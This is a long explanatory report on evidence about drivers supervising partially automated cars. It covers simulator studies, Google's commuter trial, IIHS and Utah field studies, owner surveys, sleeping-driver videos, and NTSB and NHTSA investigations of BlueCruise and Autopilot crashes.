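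A monitoring system that checks only where drivers are looking would not have flagged any of these 21 drivers in the last seconds before impact. A steering-wheel sensor would also have missed the problem in any driver who was holding the wheel.

Drivers' behaviour in the half hour before the obstacle was more revealing. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis of the same drives by Tivesten and others, in which 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead. Drivers who stared fixedly at the middle of the road or responded slowly to reminders were also more likely to crash. A camera might therefore be more useful for tracking a driver's habits over a whole trip than for checking their gaze at any one moment. But the system would have to do more than issue reminders, because these drivers were already getting them.

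How often people look at the road can also understate how much they know about it. In *Buzz Buzz*, a doctoral thesis (Pandey, 2021), people played the game Fruit Ninja while a simulated Level 4 car drove them. Those who also received vibrations signalling what was happening on the road looked up less often than the other players, but answered more questions about the traffic correctly. This doesn't show whether they could have steered around an obstacle.

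The 28 per cent is hard to interpret because the Volvo study had no comparison group driving by hand, so nobody knows how many people would have hit the object without any automation. The test was also hard. Stopping from 43 mph takes about 90 feet of hard braking, so a driver who relied on the brakes alone had to begin within about 1.7 seconds. However, drivers could also steer around the object, and they could have glimpsed it several seconds earlier as they came over a crest. The study doesn't show that the training was useless, because the drivers with the briefest instructions were also the ones whose car braked by itself. The drivers rated their trust only afterwards, when those who had hit the object had a good reason to say they had thought the car would stop.

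None of that explains why some people never reached for the wheel. In later trials with the same event, the car issued a takeover request beforehand and nobody crashed, so the drivers were evidently able to respond when warned that they had to.

With only 76 drivers, the true miss rate for people like these could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 39 per cent. Even 19 per cent is above the 10 per cent at which, in the earlier example, a driver's inattention cancels out a tenfold improvement in the software. But the experiment tested one difficult kind of failure, and a real car would also have failures that are much easier to catch.

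Victor and colleagues concluded that designers can either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the car is only assisting an active driver. The first is Google's answer, and the second is close to Norman's. The study therefore supports both sides' objection to a car that drives almost perfectly but depends on its owner to handle the exceptions.

### Seeing the hazard but acting later

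In the Volvo study, the system worked very well for half an hour, which could have given drivers a false belief about what it could do. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, left little room for such a belief by telling participants that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard. In a simulator at the University of Leeds, 48 people drove through a town at 30 mph, twice manually and twice hands-off with Level 2 automation. Pedestrians walked into the road and an oncoming car turned across the driver's path, but in half of the events the pedestrian or car stopped before becoming a danger.

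Drivers watched the road well under automation, spotting the real hazards as early as they did when driving manually. That fits earlier simulator studies, which Lee and colleagues say found no major differences in hazard perception between manual and Level 2 driving. Under automation, drivers looked half a second sooner at one of the pedestrians who stopped at the kerb.

However, people using automation began braking or steering later than people driving by hand, by 0.97 seconds for a pedestrian from the left, 0.64 seconds for one from the right and 1.05 seconds for the turning car. At 30 mph, a car travels 44 feet in a second. People driving by hand tended to respond before a possible danger became a real one, while those using automation tended to wait and see.

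Some of this delay may have come from the instructions. Participants were told to keep the automation on as much as possible, and any braking or real steering switched it off, so someone who took the instructions seriously would wait until they were sure. But owners have a similar reason to wait, because intervening interrupts the automation they paid for. And if people delay by most of a second even when they know the car will not react to a pedestrian, honest marketing and good training may not fully solve the problem.

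Lee and colleagues also cite a study by Hussain and others in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures when they had their hands on the wheel. That seems to contradict the Volvo result. Having hands on the wheel may save time only once a driver has decided to act, in which case it wouldn't help a driver who still expects the car to brake.

If waiting is the problem, a design in which the driver never stops steering might avoid it. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 people in a virtual-reality simulator at Delft University of Technology. The car overtook slower traffic on a country road at 31 mph, and on every automated run it headed towards a motorcyclist without warning. On half of these runs, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together (shared control). On the other half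 they took turns, and a firm enough push on the wheel cut out the automation until the driver let go.

Drivers reacted sooner with shared control than with turn-taking, and kept a longer time margin to the motorcyclist. The difference in reaction time was large, at 1.33 standard deviations, but part of it may come from how the researchers timed the two modes. They stopped the clock when the driver's force on the wheel opposed the automation's in shared control, but only when the driver pushed hard enough to take over in turn-taking. The time margin is the fairer comparison, and it was about a third of a standard deviation longer with shared control. This is encouraging for Norman's idea of collaboration between driver and car, but the participants could not brake, and George and colleagues regard the findings as preliminary.

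### What a staged failure can show

People in a simulator know they can't get hurt, so they may wait longer to intervene than they would on a real road. That would make drivers look worse than they are. A test track only reduces this problem, since the drivers in Victor's study had a backup driver on board and the car they might hit was inflatable.

The frequency of the failures probably has the opposite effect. Lee's drivers met a hazard or a possible one about once a minute. George's met a silent failure on every automated run, each less than a mile long. The Volvo drivers reached their obstacle after only about 22 miles. If a car failed once per 10,000 miles, an average owner would wait ten months for a failure. Participants who have already seen several failures know they are there to deal with them, and researchers sometimes keep them alert in other ways too. In *Impact of Partially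 Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study in which the car drifts into the oncoming lane, participants received constant reminders that other people were using the road, which a real driver on an empty road does not get.

Researchers can at least make the failures realistic. That study copied the drift from test drives with Volkswagen and Tesla systems on a winding country road, and *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* based its real-vehicle tests on two crashes in which the car gave no warning. Reproducing the months of driving before a failure is much harder. Most of these experiments gave people well under an hour with the automation. That is long enough to detect a vigilance decrement, and apparently long enough for some people to trust a car too much, but too short to capture complacency that builds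 up over a year of ownership or anything useful that owners learn in that year about where their car tends to go wrong.

Experiments let researchers control who uses the automation and where, which drivers decide for themselves on real roads. Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025), in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, let 29 people in a simulator switch cruise control on and off as they liked. The participants used it less in heavy traffic with roadworks. This is sensible, but it means that miles driven with automation are likely to be easier, so a low crash rate on them might have little to do with the automation or the driver.

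Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who gets which condition, or in what order. Lee's drivers all drove through the same kind of town in both modes, in a balanced order, so easier roads or better drivers cannot explain the extra second. In the Volvo study, the researchers chose who had to hold the wheel, so the finding that holding it didn't help is fairly convincing. But they could not choose who trusted the car, so the drivers with high trust may have crashed because of it, or they may have been less careful to begin with.

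## What drivers do and say when using these systems on real roads

Google ran the best-known trial of how people behave once a self-driving car becomes routine. In autumn 2012 it let employees from outside its self-driving team use its Lexus test cars on the freeway part of their commute. According to Waymo, the volunteers drove to the freeway and merged by hand, then settled into a lane and switched the system on. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage, they had to pay attention all the time and they might need to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to pay attention, and they knew cameras were filming them. In a speech published by Waymo (2019), its chief executive John Krafcik said Google had also threatened to take the car away from anyone who broke the rules.

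The volunteers all said the car made their commute less stressful and tiring, and one woman had the energy to exercise and cook dinner afterwards. But the cameras showed people texting, putting on make-up and curling their eyelashes. One driver turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone with. Another fell asleep at about 56 mph, and Krafcik said this video made Google shut the project down after a few weeks of testing.

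The company's accounts differ slightly on the date. In the earliest account, from 2015, the volunteers started in autumn 2012. Krafcik, who did not join until 2015, put the test in early 2013, and Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017) also dates the filmed drives to 2013. Most likely the trial began in late 2012 and the driver fell asleep early the next year, although that would be somewhat longer than "a few weeks".

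Krafcik concluded that better driver-assistance systems tempt people to trust them too much. Within a couple of days of the nap, the company decided to work only on cars that never need a person to step in.

Google based a big decision on a small trial that it never published as a study. Its public accounts don't give the number of drivers, the share who misbehaved or how the same people behaved in their own cars. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech* calls the episode part of Waymo's "corporate narrative", and Waymo was already promoting a driverless service when it first showed the videos in 2017. Still, a signed promise, a camera and the threat of losing the car did not keep everyone attentive for even a few weeks. An ordinary owner has less reason to behave, since no employer will watch the footage.

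### A month with the car

The IIHS and the AgeLab at MIT have since filmed ordinary drivers and counted what they did. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes ten people who each spent a month driving a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. By the end, they were more than three times as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These are corrected figures. IIHS first reported that disengagement roughly doubled, then found mistakes in how its staff had coded the Volvo footage and recoded all of it.

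A larger study followed 29 people as they each drove the same model for four weeks. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of data collection, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The first group drove before either update, the second had improved lane-centring, and the third also had revised attention reminders. Every version required hands on the wheel.

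Drivers in all three groups ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than without it, whether they used the system a lot or hardly at all. The first two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first, as one would expect if drivers grow complacent when a system works well. The third group stayed about the same, but only because its drivers were distracted more than 30 per cent of the time from the beginning. This result can't be attributed to the new reminders, because the researchers had also changed how they recruited and had chosen people who drove a lot on highways. Ian Reagan, who led the study, said he could not tell whether the software explained the differences between groups.

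Drivers also do plenty of other things in ordinary cars. A large American study of normal driving found some observable distraction in 52 per cent of it, and the figure is presumably higher than 30 per cent because the researchers counted more kinds of activity. The 30 per cent is therefore less informative than the comparison with the same people's unassisted driving.

Another team from the IIHS and the AgeLab gave a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation, again for a month. The car monitored their attention only through a sensor in the steering wheel. If the sensor did not detect the driver's hands, the car displayed a reminder, then gave louder and more insistent alerts. As a last resort, it slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

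The 14 drivers covered just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. The driver had at least one hand on the wheel in roughly half of these cases, so many warnings were false alarms about hands, though the driver may still have been looking away from the road. Drivers usually responded to the first reminder within about three seconds. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

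Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 per cent, while the rate of escalations fell by 64 per cent. If both rates are per mile, a reminder in the fourth week was about 71 per cent less likely to escalate than one in the first (0.36 / 1.26 ≈ 0.29).

If the drivers had been paying more attention to the road, they should have needed fewer reminders as well as fewer escalations. Instead, they needed more reminders but answered them faster, which suggests that they had learned what the car required and when. The video supports this interpretation. As the month went on, the drivers looked away more, did more unrelated things and had both hands off the wheel more often, both during the warnings and in the ten seconds before and after them. They also took their hands off again sooner after a warning stopped. Alexandra Mueller, who led this study, concluded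 that escalating reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do, but do not necessarily make them more attentive.

The drivers may still have been safer in week four than in week one, because a crash becomes more likely the longer a lapse in attention lasts, and a quick response to a reminder interrupts the lapse. IIHS accepts that the effect on safety is hard to measure, but argues that short lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them is of little use. The study also looked at attention only in the few seconds around the warnings, which leaves out most of the driving. With 14 people and 72 escalations, one person's habits could have affected the trend considerably.

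### Drivers who seem to pay attention when it counts

Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT reached a much more favourable conclusion in their 2019 study of Tesla owners. They filmed owners in their own cars and examined thousands of moments when the driver took control back from Autopilot. The owners mostly showed what the study called "functional vigilance", meaning that they noticed trouble well enough, given that they could choose when and where to use Autopilot. The manual requires drivers to watch the road continuously, so a driver who reads a text on an empty, straight road but looks up before a junction would violate it, but may still be functionally vigilant.

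This is a sensible way to judge a driver, since safety depends on someone catching the failures. But Autopilot needed help often in those years, so its drivers had plenty of practice and reminders that it could go wrong. They were supervising mediocre software, for which the theory predicts a low miss rate. Their vigilance is weak evidence of how vigilant someone would be in a car that has not made a serious mistake for a year. A study of takeovers also captures mainly the problems that drivers noticed. If a driver was looking at a phone and the car narrowly avoided trouble without help, there was no takeover to examine.

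*Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger evidence on this side. The researchers lent 30 commuters around Salt Lake City one of five cars with Level 2 automation for six to eight weeks. None had used such a system before. They first received written, spoken and video instruction and practised on the road for an hour. The researchers encouraged them to use the automation on interstates whenever they felt comfortable, and the commuters used it there more than 70 per cent of the time.

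Once a week, on a day chosen at random, the participants had to drive without automation. The researchers compared this day with another day that week with similar weather. They covered the automation indicator on the monitor with painter's tape until everything else in the video had been coded, so that the coders' expectations wouldn't bias the coding. They analyzed 297 hours of video, 124 of them with automation on.

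This design let the researchers compare automated driving with stretches that participants chose to drive by hand on days when automation was available, roughly as most field studies do. They could also compare it with days when participants had no choice but to drive by hand.

| Behaviour with automation on | Compared with driving by hand by choice | Compared with days when automation was off limits |
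|---|---|---|
| Text messaging | More | No significant difference |
| All side activities combined | More | No significant difference |
| Visible sleepiness | More | No significant difference |
| Listening to the radio | More | More |

Most of the apparent harm from automation disappears in the second comparison, probably because people use automation on easy stretches of road, where they also text whether or not it is on. Participants did use the automation less when traffic, weather or roadworks made driving harder.

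An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a commuter spends half the trip on easy road and half in heavy traffic. With or without automation, the commuter texts 10 per cent of the time on easy road and 2 per cent in traffic. Automation is on for 90 per cent of the easy half and 20 per cent of the half in traffic. Texting then takes up about 8.5 per cent of the time with automation on and 2.9 per cent with it off. An observer would conclude that automation had tripled the texting, though it had no effect. On a day without automation, the commuter would text 6 per cent of the time, which is between the other two figures. Most of the measures in the Utah study followed this pattern.

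The same problem could affect the Volvo results, since those drivers also decided when to use Pilot Assist. It would explain why they were more distracted with it on. It less easily explains why the ten drivers in the earlier Volvo study changed so much in a month, unless they also changed where they used the system. The Utah drivers also texted more after the first week, both on days with automation and on days without it. Cooper and colleagues therefore think the drivers were getting comfortable in the car, and not necessarily with the automation. The drivers also got more warnings from the automation as the weeks went on, which suggests they were supervising it less strictly.

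The Utah study does not prove that automation is harmless. In the second comparison, texting, sleepiness and total side activities were still slightly higher with automation, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A study of 30 people could easily miss a moderate effect. The researchers also counted activities and yawns, so they would have missed a driver who was looking at the road but thinking about something else. They acknowledge that people may behave better on camera and that six to eight weeks may be too short. The study also did not measure whether drivers caught failures, which is the most important outcome.

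The Utah study weakens the claim that automation makes people use their phones more, but not the claim that people miss the system's failures. Someone who texts the same amount with or without automation may be safe enough when driving by hand, because they have to look up to stay in the lane. Automation keeps the car in the lane anyway, so the same amount of texting may come in longer stretches.

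Mary Cummings, then a professor at Duke University, told Business Insider that people will never be able to intervene reliably enough to make these systems safe. Neither the MIT study nor the Utah study supports a claim that absolute. They also don't establish how reliable a driver has to be, which depends on how often the car needs someone to take over.

### What owners say about themselves

Owners mostly describe themselves as careful. For *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (2021), Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues surveyed drivers in the winter of 2020–21, and about 640 answered the questions about partial automation. Eighty-eight per cent agreed that they monitored the car's performance most of the time. Sixty-two per cent said they always watched the road ahead with the automation on, compared with 79 per cent when driving by hand. About 22 per cent agreed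 that they did other things while the car was driving, and reported texting was somewhat more common than in manual driving.

The questionnaire told respondents that a driver's eyes must stay on the road before asking where they looked, which gave them some encouragement to give the right answer. The researchers also recruited through Tesla owners' clubs, car forums, charging stations and Toyota's staff, so the sample probably had a higher share of enthusiasts than drivers in general. The IIHS video is a better guide to how much people do besides driving, because people are bad at noticing their own lapses and may not want to admit the ones they notice.

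The gap between 79 and 62 per cent is harder to dismiss, because the same people answered both questions and anyone trying to look good would have had good reason to say "always" both times.

The same group also interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and a test version of Full Self-Driving, with less reassuring results. In *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2023) summarise the interviews as linking over-trust to drivers taking their eyes off the road, letting their minds wander or driving tired, with some falling asleep. Interviews can show how a person came to treat a Level 2 car as though it drove itself, but not what share of owners do so.

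Critics often blame the systems' names and advertising. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists across ten countries. Two-thirds believed that advertising overstates what driver-assistance systems can do, and 30 per cent picked misunderstanding or misuse of the systems as the leading safety problem. Brembo, an Italian brake maker, paid for the survey, which did not measure how drivers themselves understand the advertising. A California judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively, according to a news report cited by the Office of Senator Markey, but a misleading name does not necessarily change how people drive.

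A modest name isn't enough to keep drivers attentive. Volvo called its system Pilot Assist and required hands on the wheel, yet its drivers still ate and used their phones more with it on. A name that promises more could still make drivers less attentive in the first weeks, as Lee and See's account of trust predicts. Comparing Tesla owners with Volvo owners can't show whether it does, because the cars also differ in how much they can do.

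### Forty-three videos of sleeping drivers

NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them posted in 2026. In September of that year Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US transportation secretary about the findings. According to his office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), he asked whether the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, knew of such videos, what data it had on inattentive or drowsy drivers in crashes, and what it would have to find before it treated Tesla's driver monitoring as a safety defect.

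Some of the people in such videos may not be asleep. Nordhoff and colleagues suggested in 2021 that drivers might stage naps for attention. InsideEVs reported that the person in one recent clip told commenters that their eyes were open. Witnesses can also be wrong. Colorado police received a report of a Tesla on Interstate 70 with its driver and passenger apparently asleep, but never found the car.

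Hoaxes are unlikely to explain all of the evidence, though. A Tesla driver in Ontario faced a charge in November 2026 for sleeping at the wheel (Fadilpasic, 2026, *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*). Eric Secrist, a full-time Uber driver in Wyoming, told Cowboy State Daily that he had accidentally dozed off with Full Self-Driving on during the long drive home after longer trips (*Reports Of Tesla Driver Blissfully Asleep While Driving On I-70 In Colorado*, 2026). These cases suggest that the car's monitoring does not always prevent drivers from falling asleep.

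The 17 videos don't show how often drivers fall asleep, because they include only naps that somebody saw, filmed and posted, and that NBC then found. They amount to about one for every 100,000 of Tesla's 1.74 million paying Full Self-Driving customers. In the Delft survey, about 1 per cent of drivers admitted to sleeping at least occasionally with the automation on. The same share of Tesla's customers would be about 17,000 people, a thousand times the number of videos.

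The survey figure is not reliable either, because it comes from seven people, three of whom claimed that they *always* slept. The average answer about sleeping while driving by hand was also slightly above "never", so a few respondents were probably joking or clicking carelessly. The true number could be between the two estimates or outside them.

Even a good count would need something to compare it with. Cooper and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the drivers asleep in online videos would also have fallen asleep in an ordinary car and gone off the road. People have always dozed at the wheel, but in an ordinary car this rarely lasts long enough for someone to film it. Automation may have made an old problem visible, and it may have saved some of the people in the videos.

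The system may also be why some of these drivers were on the road. A tired driver who would once have stopped at a motel might carry on because the car can steer. To measure this effect, researchers would need to know how many tired people set off or kept going, as well as how many of them fell asleep. Video from the next lane doesn't provide those numbers.

### Would it help to tell drivers more?

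Teaching drivers about these systems and naming the systems accurately can correct over-trust, but these measures help much less when a driver's attention drifts anyway. The field evidence includes examples of both problems.

NBC's investigation included an owner who slept at the wheel because the system had improved, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом*. This looks like over-trust, and someone could at least try to argue the owner out of it. Secrist, however, dozed off because he was tired, and he describes it as an accident, so it is hard to see what a lesson on the system's limits would have changed. Raffi Krikorian's case seems to fall somewhere in between. In *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, Krikorian (2026) wrote about crashing while using Full Self-Driving and blamed near-perfect performance for making drivers complacent.

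Google's volunteers had signed a description of their job, so they had no excuse for misunderstanding it. But a driver can understand the rule and still believe that nothing will go wrong in the next few seconds, and that belief is nearly always correct. The car with good software in the earlier table fails once per 10,000 miles. At 65 mph it travels about 480 feet in five seconds, so the chance of a failure during a five-second look at a phone is about one in 110,000. A driver who keeps glancing at a phone will have that belief confirmed thousands of times.

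The risk from brief glances away from the road adds up. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year in this car will experience about 1.2 failures a year. If the driver is doing something else 30 per cent of the time, as the third Volvo group was, and failures come at random, then about once every three years a failure will happen while the driver is distracted. Not every such failure would cause a crash, and a driver with good functional vigilance would put the phone down where trouble was more likely. Still, teaching people to act on a risk they will hardly ever see, during a task they find dull, is much harder than correcting a mistake about what the car can do.

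This may be why the evidence on training is mixed. Cooper's participants had an unusually thorough introduction and showed little extra distraction. The introduction may have helped, but all of them received it, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Most of the Volvo drivers on the test track near Gothenburg had attended a session on the car's limitations, and some of them still drove into the obstacle.

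Teaching drivers helps least against sleepiness, and Tesla has given drivers conflicting messages about it. Its manuals require a fully attentive driver. But after a software update in 2025, some cars that detected a drowsy driver displayed the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", according to WIRED reporting cited in Krishnamoorthi's letter. A driver could reasonably take this as advice to switch on Full Self-Driving (FSD), which needs supervision, when they are least able to supervise it. NHTSA has told Tesla that promoting the system to drowsy drivers is inconsistent with the company's manuals.

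## What crash investigations found

Field studies record many drivers looking away, but the software rarely fails while they do. Crash investigators start with a failure that nobody caught and work back to what the driver and the car were doing. The most detailed investigation involving partial automation is the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), on two crashes eight days apart in 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit a car that had stopped in its lane at night. Three people died, all drivers of the stopped cars.

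### The last five seconds in San Antonio

On 24 February 2024 a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston from San Antonio, following the car's directions to a charging station. At 9:48 p.m. his Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10, where the limit is 70. A Honda CR-V had stopped ahead in the same lane. The NTSB could not establish why, but the Honda's driver had about four times the legal limit of alcohol in his blood. The road was straight, lit and nearly empty, and the Honda was in view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away before the crash, which killed the Honda's driver.

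A camera on the Ford's steering column tracked its driver's eyes. The distances in this table follow from the car's speed.

| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | For how long | Distance to the Honda when the look began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | Console screen | 1.4 s | 548 ft |
| 3.6 | Road | 0.4 s | 394 ft |
| 3.2 | Console screen | 1.6 s | 351 ft |
| 1.6 | Road | 0.4 s | 175 ft |
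| 1.2 | Console screen | 1.0 s | 131 ft |
| 0.2 | Road | 0.2 s | 22 ft |

Hard braking from that speed takes about 265 feet. When the driver first looked up, he had a little over a second to recognise the danger and brake. By his second look, he could no longer stop in time and could only have swerved or braked to hit the Honda at a lower speed.

A driver can look at the road for 0.4 seconds and miss a car. The NTSB cites laboratory studies in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. They spotted most hazards when half the clips contained one, but missed 57 per cent when only one clip in 100 did. A stopped car on an empty highway is much rarer than that. At night, its lights also look much like those of a moving car until they appear to grow, which takes longer than a glance to notice.

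BlueCruise treated a driver as distracted only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds reset the timer. This driver's longest look away in the last five seconds was 1.6 seconds, so he got no warning. He watched the road for only one of those five seconds, but the software recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Under this rule, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 and repeat this for the whole trip without getting a warning, while watching the road only 4 per cent of the time.

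The car had warned him twice, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. At the second warning, the Honda was in plain view about 880 feet ahead. He presumably looked up, since the warnings did not escalate, but within three seconds he was looking at the screen again. He spent 14 to 20 of the 30 seconds before impact looking away. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, now wants drivers to look at the road for two seconds before the car resets its count of time spent looking away. That might have kept his eyes on the road while he could still stop. He might not have braked even then, since some drivers in the Volvo trial near Gothenburg hit an obstacle they were looking at.

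The car did not brake either, partly by design. Above 65 mph, its cruise control ignored any vehicle that the sensors had never registered as moving. Ford told investigators that the software can mistake distant signs and bridges for stopped cars, and that braking for them would affect surrounding traffic. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system without that cut-off, but Ford did not expect current systems of this type to recognise a stationary car at night and at highway speed. In practice, the driver was therefore the only fallback for this hazard. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph rule.

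The NTSB blamed distraction that stemmed from over-reliance on the automation. The camera data prove the distraction, but the NTSB inferred the over-reliance. People look at navigation screens in ordinary cars too, and each of the driver's last three looks at the screen was shorter than the two seconds that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices allow. The two warnings are better evidence of over-reliance. At 75 mph a car covers 550 feet in five seconds, and someone steering by hand would struggle to look away for that long without drifting out of the lane.

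The NTSB also thought the driver understood the system's limits, because he had bought the car new, driven it nearly 12,000 miles and talked knowledgeably about it to Ford. But he may well not have known about a rule that was missing from the manual, so some of what looks like complacency could have been an honest mistake about what the car would do.

### Alcohol, speed and a phone in Philadelphia

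The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, in a work zone on Interstate 95 with a 45 mph limit. A 23-year-old woman's Ford was travelling at 72 mph when it hit a Hyundai that had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota to help. The Hyundai and Toyota drivers both died. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the legal limit, and a laboratory also found cannabis in her blood.

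Throughout the last five seconds before impact, the monitoring software recorded with high confidence that the driver was looking through the windshield. But a still image from two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators then had another person sit in the same position in the same model of car and look at a phone held in the same place. The software classified that person as looking at the road.

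It is unclear how much over-reliance on BlueCruise contributed to this crash. The NTSB never interviewed the driver, could not examine her phone and did not know how familiar she was with the system. It inferred over-reliance from the way she held the phone, which would have avoided alerts, and from a warning for looking away that she received 26 seconds before the crash. But the car's log shows that less than two minutes before impact, with BlueCruise off, the car was already doing 77 mph and the camera recorded her eyes as off the road. She was therefore probably speeding and looking away before the hands-free system was on. BlueCruise may have made it easier to carry on doing both, but a drunk driver who is speeding with a phone in hand can easily crash without automation, and alcohol plays a part in about 30 per cent of American road deaths.

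Speed mattered at least as much. The Hyundai was visible for about five seconds at the speed she was driving, and would have been visible for nearly eight at the speed limit. The Ford's radar and camera detected a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, and the software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to react.

### What the NTSB held against Ford and the regulators

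For both crashes, the NTSB's statement of probable cause starts with the driver's failure to respond. In San Antonio, the NTSB attributed this to distraction stemming from over-reliance. The contributing factors were the Honda's position in the lane and the car's inability to detect the Honda. In Philadelphia, the NTSB listed impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and then distraction. The contributing factors were the driver's speed and Ford's failure to tie BlueCruise properly to the car's own speed-limiting system. The NTSB criticised the flawed driver monitoring at length in its findings but did not include it in either statement of cause.

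Those findings include other faults in the design. Drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking and still use BlueCruise. The speed-limiting system was optional and let them set a speed 20 mph over the limit. They could also drive hands-free in work zones with reduced speed limits.

Ford had nonetheless built one of the more careful systems on the market. It used a camera to watch the driver's eyes and allowed hands-free driving only on mapped highways. After its first Tesla investigation, the NTSB had asked six other carmakers for better checks on drivers' attention and for limits on where their systems would work. Consumer Reports and the IIHS had rated BlueCruise favourably against its rivals. Supporters of designing around human limits can treat the NTSB's findings as a list of repairs, most of which need only new software. Someone on Google's side could reply that Ford had already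 made the repairs that earlier crashes called for, and that drivers then found a gap those repairs didn't cover.

The NTSB also blamed federal regulators. The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring, no design guidelines for Level 2 systems and no rule requiring cars to record what those systems were doing before a crash. NHTSA planned to work on a recording rule but dropped the plan in 2025. It also missed Congress's November 2024 deadline for requiring technology that stops drunk people from driving.

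NHTSA has done more about braking. From September 2029, most new cars must be able to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and must at least start braking at up to 90 mph. The NTSB estimated that the Ford in San Antonio would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph if it had begun to brake at the distance a car needs to stop from 62 mph. In rear-end collisions, the risk of serious or fatal injury is about 76 per cent at 74 mph and under 1 per cent at 39 mph. Unlike better monitoring, automatic braking would work even if the driver never looked up.

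Ford told investigators that its balance between missed hazards and needless braking was consistent with the rest of the industry. In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026), which cannot order changes, gave Ford 90 days to say what it would do about two recommendations. The first was to make driver monitoring add up short glances away from the road and recognise a phone in the driver's line of sight. The second was to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and to curb speeding.

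### Four earlier Tesla crashes

At the NTSB's meeting on the Ford crashes, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, listed four earlier investigations, all involving Teslas on Autopilot, and said that over-reliance had played a role in each (*Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*).

- In Williston, Florida, in May 2016, a Tesla drove into a truck that was crossing the highway, in the first fatal American crash involving partial automation. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and in that time the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.
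- In Culver City, California, in January 2018, a Tesla ran into a parked fire truck. Its driver did not respond to a hazard that an attentive person would have had time to avoid.
- In Mountain View, California, in March 2018, the driver who died had been playing a game on his phone.
- In Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, another Tesla driver died after hitting a crossing truck, in a sequence that Homendy said closely resembled Williston.

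The evidence of inattention is stronger in some of the four cases than in others. In all but Mountain View, the NTSB says it inferred that drivers were disengaged because they did not respond to an obvious hazard. This is a little circular, since inattention is supposed to explain that lack of response. A driver could also have seen the truck and expected the car to brake, as many of the Volvo drivers did. Eye-tracking data like Ford's can distinguish inattention from this expectation, and the two need different remedies.

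After Mountain View, the NTSB asked NHTSA to help develop monitoring standards that would account for foreseeable misuse, meaning that drivers ignore the instructions in ways a maker could reasonably have expected. Six years later, the United States still had no such standards, and the NTSB replaced the request with a more specific one. Homendy uses the adaptive cruise control in her Subaru but leaves the lane-centring off because, she said, "I will get distracted."

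### The recall of two million Teslas

Unlike the NTSB, NHTSA can force a recall. In August 2021 it opened an investigation into Autopilot after a series of Teslas hit emergency vehicles parked at crash scenes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot's checks on drivers might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks.

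NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024. In 211 of the 467 crashes it analysed, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. The NTSB's cases, a much smaller set, showed the same pattern. NHTSA concluded that drivers expected more of Autopilot than it could do, and that this had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. It immediately opened a second inquiry, into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update were still crashing.

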